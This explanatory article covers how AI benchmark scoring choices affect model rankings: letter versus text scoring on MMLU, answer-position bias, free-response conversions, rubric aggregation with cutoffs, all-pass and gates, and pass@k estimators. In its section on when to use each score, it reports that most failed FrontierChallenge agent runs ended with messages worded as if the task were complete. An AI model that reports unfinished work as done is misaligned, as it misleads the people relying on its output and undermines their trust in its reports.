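| Generated answer | The question and all options | The letter that a parsing rule finds in the response |

Letter scoring is more lenient than requiring the model to generate the letter, because the model gets credit whenever the right letter is the most likely of the four. This holds even if its most likely next token is the word "Zygote", which would get no credit as a generated answer.

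Text scoring tends to favor short options, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a two-token option with a probability of 0.3 per token scores 0.09 and beats a six-token option with 0.6 per token, which scores about 0.047. Most scorers therefore divide the log probability by the number of tokens or characters, and the long option then wins. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that wording also affects the score, because a model assigns lower probabilities to words that were rare in its training data. It can therefore lose credit for an answer it knows in other words.

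Probabilities are easy to get from openly available models, but companies that sell access to their models don't always provide them. Evaluators who want to include those models usually have to use generated answers.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023 the choice between these methods caused a public dispute. The Open LLM Leaderboard listed LLaMA-65B at 48.8% on MMLU, while Meta had reported about 64%. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Three teams had written programs for the same MMLU questions, and each program determined the model's answer differently.

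The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, used letter scoring. HELM, an evaluation package from Stanford, required the model to generate the letter. The leaderboard relied on the LM Evaluation Harness, a package from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the option's text. Hugging Face ran all three on eight models:

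| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B came first under the Harness and third under the other two programs. Five of the 28 pairs of models swapped order between the original code and the Harness, which gives a tau of 0.64. LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower under the Harness than under the original code, but Falcon-7B scored 9.6 points higher, so the Harness was not simply stricter.

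Some of the rank changes at the bottom mean little, because under the original code the last three models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. By the correction formula, they knew less than 3% of the answers. The prompts also differed slightly between the programs, which may explain why Falcon-40B did better under HELM than under the more lenient letter scoring.

Volunteers then rewrote the Harness code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Hugging Face did not claim letter scoring was the best method, and noted that restricting models to four letters may help weak ones too much.

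### Changing the order and the symbols

Letter scoring turned out to have a weakness of its own. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested eleven open models, from Phi-2 to Llama-2-70B, on all 14,042 MMLU questions. They began with letter scoring and then made small changes that should not matter to someone who knows the answers. In one experiment they moved the correct answer to the same position in every question:

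| Position of the correct answer | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Yi-34B | Tau with the standard ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in MMLU | 41.8% | 46.4% | 73.4% | |
| Always A | 66.4% | 30.8% | 66.2% | 0.455 |
| Always B | 30.4% | 69.4% | 75.2% | 0.527 |
| Always C | 36.3% | 50.1% | 78.1% | 0.527 |
| Always D | 23.4% | 28.2% | 73.9% | 0.855 |

Llama-2-7B-chat rose from tenth to second when the correct answer was always B, and Llama-2-7B rose from last to first when it was always A, so each model clearly favoured one letter.

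Putting every correct answer in the same place tests models for bias, but it doesn't estimate how wrong the MMLU leaderboard was, because no real benchmark is arranged that way. Shuffling the options is more realistic and gave a tau of 0.564, but that test covered only three of the 57 subjects, so part of the change in ranking is probably noise. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols or switched to text scoring. Small changes to the instructions, such as removing the name of the subject, barely affected the ranking.

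Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring, though they say it is still not fully robust. They prefer it because it showed less bias than letter scoring and most models did better on it than on text scoring. The models they tested date from 2023 and answered without reasoning, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models that reason first.

### Separating ability from a preference for certain answers

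A study from November 2026 examined the same problem with a statistical model. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a latent space item response model, which predicts the probability p that a given AI model answers a given question correctly:

log(p/(1 - p)) = θ + β - d

Here θ is the AI model's overall performance, β is how easy the question is, and d is the distance between the model and the question on a two-dimensional map. The fitting procedure chooses their positions, and questions that the same models tend to get right end up close together.

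Questions with the same correct answer often formed clusters on this map. One task in BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) has 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No". The model BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Both scored about 50%, as would a program that gave one answer to every question.

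Luo and colleagues then compared scoring methods on 18 open models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks. They kept the prompt the same and changed only whether the scorer compared the options' letters or their text. The clustering by correct answer was stronger under letter scoring.

To see how much this affects rankings, they went back to BIG-Bench Hard, with 1,348 models and 5,761 questions. They extended the equation with a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer, such as "Yes" or "A", is correct. They then ranked the models with and without this term, keeping all other estimates fixed.

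Without the term, two models with almost the same number of correct answers moved in opposite directions. A version of Phi-3-mini, with 3,253 correct answers, fell from 396th to 814th place, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with 3,239, rose from 344th to 97th. These were extreme cases, and the median model moved 61 places. When Luo and colleagues let the term differ from task to task, the median move fell to 22 places.

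The ranking without the term isn't necessarily better. Questions whose answer is "No" may require different skills from those whose answer is "Yes". If so, the term would remove real ability along with bias. On the 2,399 questions, the same kind of adjustment to letter scoring lowered Spearman's rho with the text-scoring ranking from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 of the models.

### The same questions without the options

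Removing the answer options is the most direct way to find out what they contribute. Chandak and colleagues did this with MMLU-Pro and with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Human annotators kept only the questions that have a single answer and make sense without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The models then answered without seeing the options, and a judge model graded the responses.

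On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20 points across the 17 models, and the best reached about 60%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the ranking on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku climbed. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune these commercial models for chat, where users ask open questions, but they did not test this explanation.

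Newer studies found smaller changes in model rankings. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's news, with and without five answer options. Without the options, accuracy fell by between 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 points for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking stayed the same under each of three judge models.

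*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions about the knowledge that different occupations require. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 62.4% to 60.3% when the questions came with six answer options, but GPT-5.4 led by 54.2% to 53.1% when they came with none. Both differences are small for a test of this size, and the rest of the ranking was similar in the two formats.

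Chen tested a group of newer models on GPQA-Diamond without the answer options, and a panel of five judge models graded the responses. The eleven models with results in both formats averaged 66% accuracy with the options and 51% without them.

The guessing formula shows how much of these gaps blind guessing could explain. The fourth column below applies it to the free-response scores:

| Study | Options | Free response | Prediction from guessing | Actual multiple-choice score |
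| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suzgun and colleagues, mean of six chatbots | 5 | 70% to 71% | 76% to 77% | 86.9% |
| Chen, mean of eleven models | 4 | 51% | 63% | 66% |
| Krishnan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 6 | 54.2% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| Krishnan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 53.1% | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Guessing accounts for nearly all of the gap in ORQA and most of it in Chen's data, but only about a third of it in the news questions. The answer options in the news questions probably helped the chatbots more because all six could search the web, and a list of possible answers can show a model which detail to look for.

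Free-response questions can also reveal damage that multiple-choice questions miss. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied pruned models, which developers have made smaller by removing some of the weights. In all four combinations of model and dataset, pruning reduced the models' ability to produce an answer more than their ability to recognise it among options. A multiple-choice ranking would therefore place a pruned model too close to the original.

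### Why evaluators still use multiple choice

Researchers still commonly use multiple-choice questions to test the strongest models. In 2026, Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on GPQA-Diamond in its original multiple-choice form. Suzgun and colleagues used multiple choice for their main results because they could score it more precisely, and they treat those results as an upper limit on accuracy with free-response questions.

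The main advantage of multiple-choice questions is that a program can grade them. The result doesn't depend on which judge model the evaluator chooses, and a model can't get credit for a vague answer that a judge might accept. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the free-response one, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the judge. Multiple choice doesn't necessarily save money. In their tests, free responses with a judge model cost about the same or less, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

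Many existing questions also don't work without their options. For example, "Which of the following is true?" has no single answer. The filter that Chandak and colleagues applied removed more than half of the questions, and the rest were disproportionately about science and mathematics, so converting a benchmark can change its subject mix as well as its format.

Raman and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model first answers the question without the options, then sees them and immediately picks a letter. Grading stays automatic, and the model can't work backwards from the options. In their experiments, multiple-choice scores from this procedure predicted free-response performance well. The procedure doesn't work with models that always reason before they answer, because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear.

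## Scoring tasks that have many requirements

A multiple-choice question has one right answer, but a request for a travel plan or a code change has many requirements. Benchmarks usually list these in a rubric, a set of criteria that the output either meets or fails. A program or a judge model marks each criterion, and the evaluator then combines the marks into one score for the task.

### Four ways to combine the criteria

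The mean criterion score is the lenient rule from the earlier four-task example, the average share of criteria met. If a task has K criteria and g is 1 for each criterion met and 0 for each one missed, the task's score is

s = (g₁ + g₂ + ... + g_K)/K

Under a threshold rule, an output passes if s reaches a cutoff such as 75%, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks passed. All-pass is a threshold rule with the cutoff at 100%. A gate is a check on one point that sets the score for the whole task to zero if the output fails it. Evaluators can add gates to any of the other rules.

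The number of criteria a model must meet to pass a task can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose every task has ten criteria. Model A meets nine of them on every task. Model B meets all ten on half of the tasks and only six on the rest. Model A passes every task if the cutoff is nine and none if it is ten, while Model B passes half of the tasks either way.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
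| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean criterion score | 90% | 80% |
| Pass at 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass at 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Pass at 95% | 0% | 50% |
| All-pass | 0% | 50% |

Any cutoff above 60% and up to 90% puts A ahead, and any higher cutoff puts B ahead. A gate can favor either model, depending on which criterion it uses. If A never cites its sources and the evaluator makes citing sources a gate, A's mean falls from 90% to zero. If the gate is one of the four criteria that B misses on its bad tasks, B's mean falls to 50% and A's stays at 90%.

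All-pass scoring is stricter than the mean criterion score, but a lower cutoff can give a task a higher or lower score than the mean. With a 75% cutoff, a task with eight of ten criteria met scores 1 instead of 0.8, but a task with seven met scores 0 instead of 0.7.

### Why all-pass scores are so low

All-pass scores fall as criteria are added for the same reason that exact match is hard on long answers: a model that meets each of K independent criteria with probability p meets all of them with probability p^K. *GDP.xlsx*, by Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), is a benchmark of 70 questions that professionals ask about their spreadsheets. Its rubrics have between 3 and 30 criteria, with an average of about 11, so the formula gives very different results for its shortest and longest rubrics:

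| Chance of meeting one criterion | 3 criteria | 11 criteria | 30 criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 51% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 57% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

On GDP.xlsx, the best of the 20 configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, meets every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts, and the median configuration does so in 19.3%. (A configuration is a model together with its settings and, in some benchmarks, the agent software that runs it.) If every rubric had 11 independent criteria, these scores would correspond to meeting about 92% and 86% of the criteria, so a gap of about six points on individual criteria would become a twofold gap in the score.

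Real criteria are not independent, because one misread table can make an answer miss several of them at once. When misses cluster like this, the all-pass score is higher for the same mean score. If a model always meets either every criterion or none, the two scores are equal.

### Moving the cutoff on EverydayBench

In *EVERYDAY BENCH*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of cutoff matters. Their benchmark has AI agents carry out 77 tasks on the live web, such as finding a studio to rent or planning a trip. Each task has 4.3 components on average, and a judge model scores each component from 1 to 5. The task's score is the weighted average of its component scores, divided by 5. An agent passes a task if its score is at least 85% (an average of at least 4.25 out of 5) and no component scores below 3.

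They then applied five different cutoffs to the same 1,463 runs of the 19 configurations in their main ranking:

| Configuration | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 85.7% | 75.3% | 54.5% | 33.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 81.8% | 74.0% | 54.5% | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 74.0% | 67.5% | 49.4% | 33.8% | 10.4% |
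| GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code | 51.9% | 44.2% | 32.5% | 20.8% | 10.4% |
| All runs of the 19 configurations | 53.86% | 44.09% | 31.72% | 18.39% | 7.38% |
| Spearman's rho with the ranking at 85% | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Spearman's rho with the ranking by mean score | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.823 | 0.753 |

About seven times as many runs pass with a 75% cutoff as with a 95% cutoff, so a pass rate means little without its cutoff. The ranking of models changes much less. Its correlation with the ranking at 85% is at least 0.94 for every cutoff up to 90%, and Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 has the highest pass rate throughout, though GPT-6 Astra ties with both at 90%.

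The correlation drops to 0.868 at 95%, where so few runs pass that a single task can change a configuration's rank. Fable 5.1 passes 12 of the 77 tasks, Opus 5.5 passes 9, and two configurations pass none. Each configuration has only one scored run per task, so some of the drop is probably noise.

Switching from a pass rate to the mean score changes the ranking more than moving the cutoff between 75% and 90% does. GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code (an agent program from the makers of the Qwen models) ranks 17th by mean score but 8th by pass rate. It is still tied for tenth at the 75% cutoff, so its low mean must come from runs below 75% that score much lower than its rivals' failed runs. A pass rate hides this difference because it counts every failed run as zero, however close the run came to passing. GPT-6 Luna in Codex moves the other way, from eighth by mean score to tenth by pass rate.

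Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Sol in Codex at five levels of reasoning effort, and here the cutoff reverses the order of two neighbouring settings:

| Reasoning effort | Pass at 75% | Pass at 85% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 58.4% | 29.9% |
| Medium | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| High | 62.3% | 39.0% |
| Extra high | 71.4% | 36.4% |
| Max | 74.0% | 45.5% |

Medium effort passes seven more tasks than high effort at the lower cutoff and eight fewer at the higher one. A user who wants usable drafts could reasonably pick medium effort, which is cheaper, while one who wants finished work would pick high effort. Each task was run only once, though, so a second set of runs might shrink either gap.

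Removing the requirement that no component score below 3 lets only five more runs pass, because the 85% cutoff already excludes most runs that would violate it. For example, if a task has four equally weighted components and one scores 2, the run reaches 85% only if the other three all score 5. Raising the minimum to 4 lowers the overall pass rate from 31.72% to 28.78%.

### Moving the cutoff on MCP-Atlas

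*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) covers more tasks and so gives a less noisy comparison. It tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require external tools such as search engines and databases. (MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to such tools.) For each task, experts listed the factual claims that a correct answer must contain, 4.7 on average. A judge model gives 1 point for each claim that the answer fully covers, half a point for partial coverage and nothing otherwise. The task's coverage is the average of these scores, and the task passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

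One task shows how the cutoff can change the result. A user asks for the abstract of a research paper and for the start date and locality of the advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns in the database tie for the highest rate. The five claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie, the three dates and the three localities. An agent that found the paper but reported only one campaign might earn 1, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 points, for a coverage of 0.60. It would pass with a cutoff of 0.50 and fail with a cutoff of 0.75.

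Bandi and colleagues report the scores at three cutoffs. The table gives six of the models with their ranks among all 20:

| Model | Mean coverage | Pass at 0.50 | Pass at 0.75 | Pass at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | 0.862 (1st) | 89.6% (3rd) | 82.2% (1st) | 71.2% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.838 (3rd) | 89.5% (4th) | 79.1% (2nd) | 63.2% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.839 (2nd) | 90.6% (1st) | 78.2% (3rd) | 61.8% (3rd) |
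| GPT-5.5 | 0.821 (5th) | 90.2% (2nd) | 75.3% (6th) | 56.4% (6th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 (8th) | 87.2% (7th) | 70.6% (7th) | 48.9% (11th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.780 (9th) | 84.1% (9th) | 69.5% (10th) | 55.0% (7th) |

The models rank in nearly the same order whether an answer must cover at least 50% or 75% of the claims to pass, with a Spearman's rho of 0.965 between the two rankings. Calculated from the published scores, rho is 0.979 between the rankings at the 75% and 90% cutoffs, and 0.992 between the rankings by mean coverage and by pass rate at 75%. But as the cutoff rises from 50% to 75%, the leader changes and GPT-5.5 drops from second place to sixth. Its answers often cover half of the claims but less often cover most of them.

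The change of leader is weaker evidence than it looks, because the top six models are within 2.1 points of each other at the 0.50 cutoff. The top pass rates are close to the maximum at that cutoff. The margin of error on a single model's pass rate is about 2.5 points at 0.75. Muse Spark leads by 8 points at 0.90.

A cutoff of 0.90 is nearly the same as all-pass on this benchmark. On any task with fewer than ten claims, one missed claim lowers coverage below 0.90, and only 4% of the tasks have more than ten. Even the strictness of the 0.75 cutoff depends on the number of claims, because it allows one missed claim out of four but none out of three.

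### Partial and complete work in science

The gap between partial credit and complete work is widest on long scientific tasks. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 research jobs, such as measuring how fast cells close a wound in a set of microscope images. For that job, the agent must submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A grader scores the whole package from 0 to 100 by averaging three judgments. The pass rate counts only packages that score at least 99.9, which allows for rounding in the average.

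Average scores ran from 67.5 to 87.9, and pass rates from 3.1% to 20.6%. The top five configurations are in the same order under both metrics, apart from ties:

| Configuration | Average score | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 87.9 | 20.6% |
| Grok 4.6 in Claude Code | 86.6 | 20.6% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 85.5 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 84.9 | 17.5% |
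| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 84.7 | 15.5% |

Within a single field, average score and pass rate often rank different models first. In quantum chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but Grok 4.6 completed 12 of the 20 tasks and Sol completed 11. In life science, Sol again had the highest average, but Kimi K3 had the highest pass rate, with two of ten tasks. In analytical chemistry, Sol had the highest average, 87.6, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only configuration to complete any of the 23 tasks, and it completed one. These differences of one or two tasks are weak evidence of which model is better at chemistry. In electrochemistry, the highest average was 94.9, but no configuration completed a task, so the pass rate could not rank the models.

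Su and colleagues also had judge models rate how the agents worked, for example whether they checked their results and kept their files consistent. The judges could not see the grader's reference outputs. Across 12 configurations, their ratings correlated with both the average score (Spearman's rho = 0.762) and the pass rate (0.799). The difference is too small to justify preferring either metric.

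*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares strict and partial credit on tasks where agents receive raw measurements from individual cells and must reach a specific biological conclusion, such as which immune cells react to a tumour. A program passes or fails each run based on its final answer. Separately, judge models read the record of the run and give partial credit for steps that a good analysis should include.

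Of 1,068 runs, 125 (11.7%) passed the check on the final answer, while 1,066 earned some rubric credit. Passing runs averaged 75.9% on the rubric and failing runs 58.7%, but the Spearman correlation between rubric score and passing was only 0.30. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, only 47 passed.

A run can pass the final-answer check while missing some of the steps listed in the rubric, so the check is not an all-pass version of the rubric. The best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 depends on which of the two scores is used. In the Claude Code harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), the model passed 16 of 63 runs. In the PI harness it passed 13, but its mean rubric score was slightly higher. The confidence intervals for the two pass rates overlap widely.

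In the failed runs, agents often identified the right cell populations but then gave the usual answer from the literature when the data supported another. They therefore earned a lot of partial credit while reaching few correct conclusions. In one task, they had to decide whether a single family of signals dominated the communication between human and monkey cells. No family dominated robustly, but many agents picked the one with the largest raw count, and only 2 of 50 runs passed.

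*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower pass rate on a related benchmark. Of the 792 runs that judge models also rated, 47 passed the final check. Of the 770 runs rated by all four judges, 725 earned some rubric credit. The strict score barely separates the leaders, because three configurations each passed 8 of 72 runs.

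### All-pass and mean scores on professional documents

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), the sister benchmark of GDP.xlsx, has 100 questions about long professional documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. The team calculates both a mean criterion score and an all-pass rate, and ranks the models by all-pass rate. In July 2026, the best of 17 models passed 30.7% of the time, and three models tied at 2%. The low scores are partly by design, because the team kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious error on it.

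They chose the strict score because an answer can be almost entirely right and still be wrong on an important point. For example, a model might list nearly all the qualifying companies but include one that a footnote excludes. A metric that measures overlap with the reference answer would still give that response a high score.

For breakdowns by field they use the mean instead. Artificial Analysis made the same choice when it adopted the benchmark: it reports all-pass as the headline and publishes only mean scores for each field. With ten questions per field, a model that passes 2% of attempts would usually have no successes at all in most fields, and the breakdown would be a column of zeros. (Artificial Analysis feeds the documents to the models differently and uses another judge model, so its scores are not comparable with those from the benchmark's makers.)

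Garre and colleagues rank models on GDP.xlsx by all-pass score alone and publish no mean criterion scores. Gemini 4 Argon leads, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. No other configuration scores above 25%. The benchmark has only 70 tasks, so the leader's score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, and the order of the two Claude models is uncertain.

A mean criterion score would be hard to interpret here because an empty response would earn roughly a third of the points. About a third of the 791 criteria are conditional ("if the response includes a tenancy, it should state the right details") or prohibit a named mistake, and an empty response meets nearly all of these. This would happen in practice, because the graders treat an agent that runs out of turns as having given an empty response. Under all-pass, an empty response scores zero, since every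 rubric also has at least one criterion that requires the response to state something.

In a less extreme case, from one of the public tasks, a user asks which codes in a medical data dictionary identify patients who are housebound or have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes and both arthritis codes. It met four of the seven criteria (57%), including one that required it to list no wrong housebound codes. Anyone who used its answer to select patients would miss those recorded only under the other five housebound codes and would see no sign that any were missing.

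### Gates

Gates are useful when a model can meet some criteria by doing nothing. Artificial Analysis runs a version of AutomationBench, a set of office tasks in simulated business software, and sorts the checks into objectives and guardrails. An objective is a change the agent must make, such as updating a customer's record. A guardrail is a condition that is already met and must stay met, such as that other customers' records are unchanged. Breaking a guardrail sets the task's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of objectives completed.

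Suppose a task has four objectives and four guardrails. The table compares a plain mean over all eight checks with the gated score:

| What the agent does | Mean over eight checks | Gated score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Completes three objectives, breaks nothing | 87.5% | 75% |
| Completes four objectives, breaks one guardrail | 87.5% | 0% |

Unlike the plain mean, the gated score distinguishes an unfinished job from a harmful one. It also keeps partial credit for legitimate progress, which all-pass scoring would remove.

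Other benchmarks use gates for different purposes. In FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software projects, an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. Other attempts are scored by the weighted share of the rubric they meet. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, and some faults rule that out regardless of the rest of the work. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis adds a gate to all-pass scoring. A response that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material invention, so the gate covers errors that the rubric doesn't list.

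A gate, which gives a submission zero if it fails a check, can reject good work when the check is unreliable. Huang and colleagues decided against gates for most of EverydayBench because one failed check, such as a cited page that won't load, may matter little to the user. Their test of the system that compares an agent's claims with the cited web pages supports that decision. The system caught 90.7% of the errors they planted, but it also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). If that check were a gate, it would wrongly zero 46% of submissions with five sound claims, assuming independent errors.

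The scoring uses one gate, which gives a submission in the wrong format zero for every component. Among six low-cost configurations, 33 of 462 runs failed for this reason, compared with 1 of 308 runs by four of the strongest configurations. The gate therefore widens the gap between cheap and expensive models. This is fair if other software has to read the files, but much less fair if a person will read them.

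### Wrong and trivial criteria

Wrong criteria lower a good model's score more under all-pass than under the mean. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's criteria demand something incorrect, and these are scattered at random. With 11 criteria per task, about one task in five contains at least one of them (1 - 0.98^11 = 20%). A perfect model would score at most 80% under all-pass but 98% under the mean. If a wrong criterion matches a common mistake, a model that makes the mistake can pass a task that a better model fails.

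Judge errors have the same effect. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an output meets, a perfect answer fails all-pass scoring 20% of the time with 11 criteria and 45% of the time with 30. With a 75% cutoff and 11 criteria, a perfect answer fails only if the judge makes at least three such errors, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

The choice of judge can still affect close rankings when a benchmark uses a threshold. When Bandi and colleagues had three judge models grade MCP-Atlas at the 0.75 cutoff, Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth, depending on the judge. They acknowledge that some of the benchmark's claims follow from only one reading of an ambiguous request, so even a perfect agent could not be sure of meeting all of them. This makes 0.75 a more defensible cutoff for their benchmark than 1.

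Trivial criteria don't affect all-pass scores, because every model meets them. Under the mean, they raise every score by the same amount and shrink the differences between models. If a third of the criteria are trivial, a 15-point gap on the rest becomes a 10-point gap overall. Nearly trivial criteria can also change the ranking if some models meet them more often than others. For example, a model that writes short answers will break fewer prohibitions than one that writes long answers, regardless of how good the answers are otherwise. With a threshold, trivial criteria make it easier to pass. If four of ten criteria are trivial, a 75% cutoff requires meeting eight, so a model needs to meet only four of the other six.

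The mean also depends on how finely the rubric divides the requirements. Splitting "gives the date and the place" into two criteria makes the date and place count as two items instead of one in the task's mean score, but leaves the all-pass score unchanged. Two teams could write rubrics with the same requirements and get different mean scores for the same outputs.

Two simple checks catch many of these problems, and Garre and colleagues used versions of both for GDP.pdf. The first is to check that the reference answer passes its own rubric, which exposes criteria that contradict it. The second is to check that a deliberately bad answer fails the criterion that the question was built to test. Scoring an empty response would also show how many points a model can earn for doing nothing.

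Neither check helps when a correct answer takes an unexpected form. Both biology benchmarks accept only conclusions from a fixed list, which can reject valid but unforeseen findings, according to their papers. The risk grows as models improve, since a stronger agent is more likely to find a sound route or conclusion that the benchmark doesn't cover.

### When to use which score

Partial credit is more informative when complete success is rare. The pass rates could not separate the three weakest models on GDP.pdf or any of the models on electrochemistry tasks, while a mean score usually can. If a model improves from meeting four of ten criteria to meeting eight on every task, its mean score doubles but its all-pass score stays at zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem with exact match on arithmetic.

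The same partial score doesn't always reflect equally useful work. Su and colleagues warn that the rubrics in FrontierChallenge differ so much that the average score is only a rough summary, and that work that scores 80 may be nearly finished on one task but worthless on another.

The case for all-pass is strongest when the user can't easily see what is missing. In FrontierChallenge, 75.5% of the failed runs in Claude Code ended with a message worded as if the task were complete. A scientist who received one of these packages would have to check all of it to find the gap, which could take much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The same applies to a list of patient codes or a tax return. For a first draft that an expert will revise anyway, meeting nine of ten criteria is worth nearly as much as meeting all ten, so the mean criterion score better reflects the draft's value to the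 user.

When a benchmark's best models already complete a reasonable share of the tasks, it is probably most useful to report the all-pass score as the headline and the mean beside it, as Artificial Analysis does for GDP.pdf. If authors doubt their criteria, a cutoff below 100% is safer, provided they publish results at several cutoffs. Readers can then see whether the rank of a model such as GPT-5.5 on MCP-Atlas depends on the cutoff.

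## Scoring repeated attempts at the same task

A model's score can vary widely from one run of a benchmark to the next. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ran 20 reasoning models 80 times each on the questions from four mathematics competitions. OpenAI's gpt-oss model, at its low effort setting, averaged 59.8% on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, an American school competition, but its single runs scored from 26.7% to 80.0%.

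Evaluators can reduce this noise by repeating every task, but they then have to decide how to score a task with five successes in eight attempts.

### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three metrics are commonly used to score repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Each is averaged over the tasks in the benchmark. For k above 1, pass@k is more lenient than pass@1, and pass^k is stricter.

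Suppose model A has a 0.7 chance of success each time it tries a task. Model B always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1 | 0.700 | 0.60 |
| Pass@3 | 0.973 | 0.60 |
| Pass^3 | 0.343 | 0.60 |
| Pass@8 | 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| Pass^8 | 0.058 | 0.60 |

Model A has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 chance of failing a task three times in a row, so its pass@3 is 0.973. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, which is its pass^3. Model B's score does not change with repeated attempts. Model A therefore ranks first under pass@1 and pass@3, while model B ranks first under pass^3 and also under pass^2, where model A scores 0.49.

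Pass@k can only rise as k grows, and pass^k can only fall, so a pass@8 from one benchmark can't be compared with a pass@3 from another.

### Estimating them from recorded attempts

An evaluator never sees the true chances, only a record of n attempts at each task, of which c succeeded. The usual estimators for one task are

pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Imagine drawing k of the n recorded attempts at random. C(n - c, k)/C(n, k) is the chance that all of the drawn attempts are failures, and C(c, k)/C(n, k) is the chance that all are successes. The evaluator computes the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks. Both estimators are unbiased if the attempts are independent, which means that they are right on average however small n is, as long as n is at least k. Hariri and colleagues credit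 the first one to a 2021 paper on code-writing models by Mark Chen and colleagues.

There is also a shortcut for pass^k. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, gives the same formula for pass@k but estimates pass^k as (c/n)^k. With eight attempts and k = 3, the two approaches give these results for a single task:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Shortcut, (c/n)^3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
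| 2 | 0.643 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.929 | 0.071 | 0.125 |
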